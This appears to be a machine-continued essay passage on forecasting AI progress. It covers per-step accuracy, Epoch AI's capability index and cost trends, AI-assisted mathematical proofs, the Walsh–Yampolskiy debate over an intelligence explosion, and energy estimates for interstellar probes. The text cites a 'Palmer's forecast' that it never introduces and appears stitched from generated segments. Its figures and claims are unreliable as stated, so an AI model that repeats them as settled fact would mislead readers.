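A gradual improvement from 95 to 99.9 percent accuracy per step can turn a many-step task that the model almost always fails into one that it usually completes. Anyone who measured only completed tasks would see a sudden jump. That jump could come earlier if the model notices and repairs its own mistakes. Neither effect can be predicted from the error curve, so the scaling law is not enough to show either that an ability will arrive on schedule or that it will require a million times as much computing.

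### The record since 2024

Epoch AI now tracks models' abilities more directly by combining the results of many tests into a single index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*.

The faster growth began with the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year in both cases, each tenfold increase went with about 20 index points for the whole frontier but only about 9 for models that do not reason. A new method thus more than doubled the apparent return on training compute. (Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which the training figure leaves out.)

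The cost of a fixed level of ability is falling even faster than the best scores are rising. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

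The performance per dollar of AI chips grows only about 1.5 times each year. The remaining factor of almost nine in the fall in cost must come from other sources, such as smaller models that do the same work, better training data and more efficient ways of running the models. Labs also use compute to find these improvements through experiments and to train large models whose answers can teach smaller ones, so the credit cannot be divided exactly. Still, a forecaster who counted only operations would have missed most of the fall in cost.

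### Proofs that no enumeration could find

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. A brute-force search for such a proof would have been hopeless. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10^120 texts of 60 characters, which matches Lloyd's estimate of how many operations the observable universe could have performed. A proof of 50,000 characters is one of 10^100,000 possible texts.

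Critics of extrapolation should take this as a warning. Neither mathematicians nor AI models find proofs by listing possible texts, so comparing the number of possible proofs with the number of operations available would have led to the wrong conclusion that no machine could ever prove a hard theorem. A model trained on existing mathematics can propose steps that are likely to help, much as AlphaGo's networks proposed moves. It can also check an argument as it goes, and a faulty step rules out every text that continues from it. One check can therefore eliminate far more candidates than anyone could list. The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a similar case.

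But the successes do not show that every theorem is within reach. Suppose some formula gave, for each provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. A program could then decide whether any statement is provable by checking every text up to that length. Logicians proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in general. So for any formula, however fast it grows, some provable statements need proofs longer than the formula's maximum. Some of those proofs would not fit into the observable universe. Cleverer searching does not help with this limit, because it reduces the number of candidates to check, not the length of the proof.

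### Walsh's arguments and the replies

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave several arguments against unlimited growth in machine intelligence. He expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that an AI able to redesign itself would then become more intelligent at an exponential rate.

One of his arguments is about diminishing returns. AI systems have often improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, even an infinite number of them adds up to only twice the first. The same sum, 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, keeps Palmer's forecast below 14 days.

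Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that diminishing returns can still add up without limit. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which eventually exceeds any number. But this series grows only as the logarithm of the number of terms, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. A machine that improved this way could keep improving without limit, but too slowly for an intelligence explosion.

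Yampolskiy's other reply is more promising. He argues that an AI's returns need not diminish, because as it improves it might also get better at finding improvements. Walsh had already objected that skill at a task differs from skill at improving oneself, noting that better speech recognition had not improved the learning algorithms behind it. That was a fair description of AI in 2016, when programs did single tasks. It fits much less well now that AI can write software and prove theorems, since improving a learning algorithm requires the same skills.

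So far, yearly gains in the best score on Epoch AI's index have not shrunk, as they would have if improvements kept halving. But developers used several times more compute each year to achieve this, so the gain per operation has fallen steeply. When compute grows more slowly, the pace of improvement will depend on how much of the shortfall better methods can make up.

Walsh also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the argument that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need for the next advance. If problems became harder at the same rate as AI improved, even exponential improvement might produce only modest progress. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes replies to Walsh's related point that speeding up a dog's brain would not enable it to play chess. One reply is that an AI could think better than people as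 well as faster, because it could represent problems in more powerful ways. This would reduce the difficulty Allen describes where progress depends on mastering a large body of knowledge, but would help less where researchers have to wait for an experiment.

Walsh's last argument is about computational complexity. Exponential growth in speed cannot keep up with a problem if the computation it requires grows faster than exponentially, and no speed makes an undecidable problem decidable. He concedes that much of the theory concerns worst cases and that AI avoids many of them by using heuristics, but adds that the quality of heuristics is also limited. The Unique Games proof has since confirmed such limits for a large family of problems, unless P = NP.

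Yampolskiy accepts that undecidable problems will stay undecidable but argues that a superintelligent machine would not need to solve them. This is a good answer to the claim that complexity rules out superhuman AI, but it implies that such a machine could not do everything. He also suggests that other kinds of computer, such as quantum ones, might avoid the limits of complexity. That is less convincing, because a quantum computer can reduce the number of steps in an unstructured search only to roughly its square root, and it cannot solve undecidable problems.

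### Estimating how hard a technology is

Debates about machine intelligence usually concern how capable AI will become. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that when something is invented also depends on how hard it is to make. The essay quotes Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI and expects that a large population of superhuman AI agents will probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after it comes into existence.

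Epoch AI divides the reasoning behind such forecasts into two claims. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it does all AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough highly capable AIs could build almost anything within a few years. Hardly anyone has tested this second claim, so the essay proposes a procedure:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies.
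2. State what the AIs can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long they would need, or what resources they would use.

One of the objections the essay addresses is that such work already exists. Economists mostly model total output, which may reveal little about any one invention. Engineers have sketched designs for probes and nanotechnology, but usually without assumptions about AI. The only public study the essay identifies that combines both approaches is Damon Binder's analysis of energy production, which found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double its solar power in a matter of weeks.

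Others object that the future is too uncertain for such estimates. Epoch AI responds with examples such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose examples that support its case, so they show only that such calculations sometimes work.

Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligent machine would do. The essay suggests first considering a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts. Any technology they could build within a few years, smarter AIs could build too. For other technologies, the disagreement narrows to what extra intelligence would add.

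At 90 percent of the speed of light, each kilogram of Cotra's spacecraft would carry about 1.2 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy. A 1,000-tonne ship would therefore need about 1.2 × 10^23 joules, even with a perfect engine and no need to brake. Humanity uses about 5 × 10^20 joules a year, so the launch would take about 230 years of the world's present energy supply. A one-tonne probe would take about twelve weeks of that supply.

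Greater intelligence might increase the energy supply, though it can't change these figures. After eight doublings of energy production, the world could produce enough for the large ship in less than a year. Those doublings might take months if energy production as a whole could double as fast as Binder calculates for solar power, or eighty years if it doubled every ten years. Most of the disagreement about the energy is therefore about how quickly machines could build power stations. The engine, and a shield against dust at that speed, would need separate estimates.
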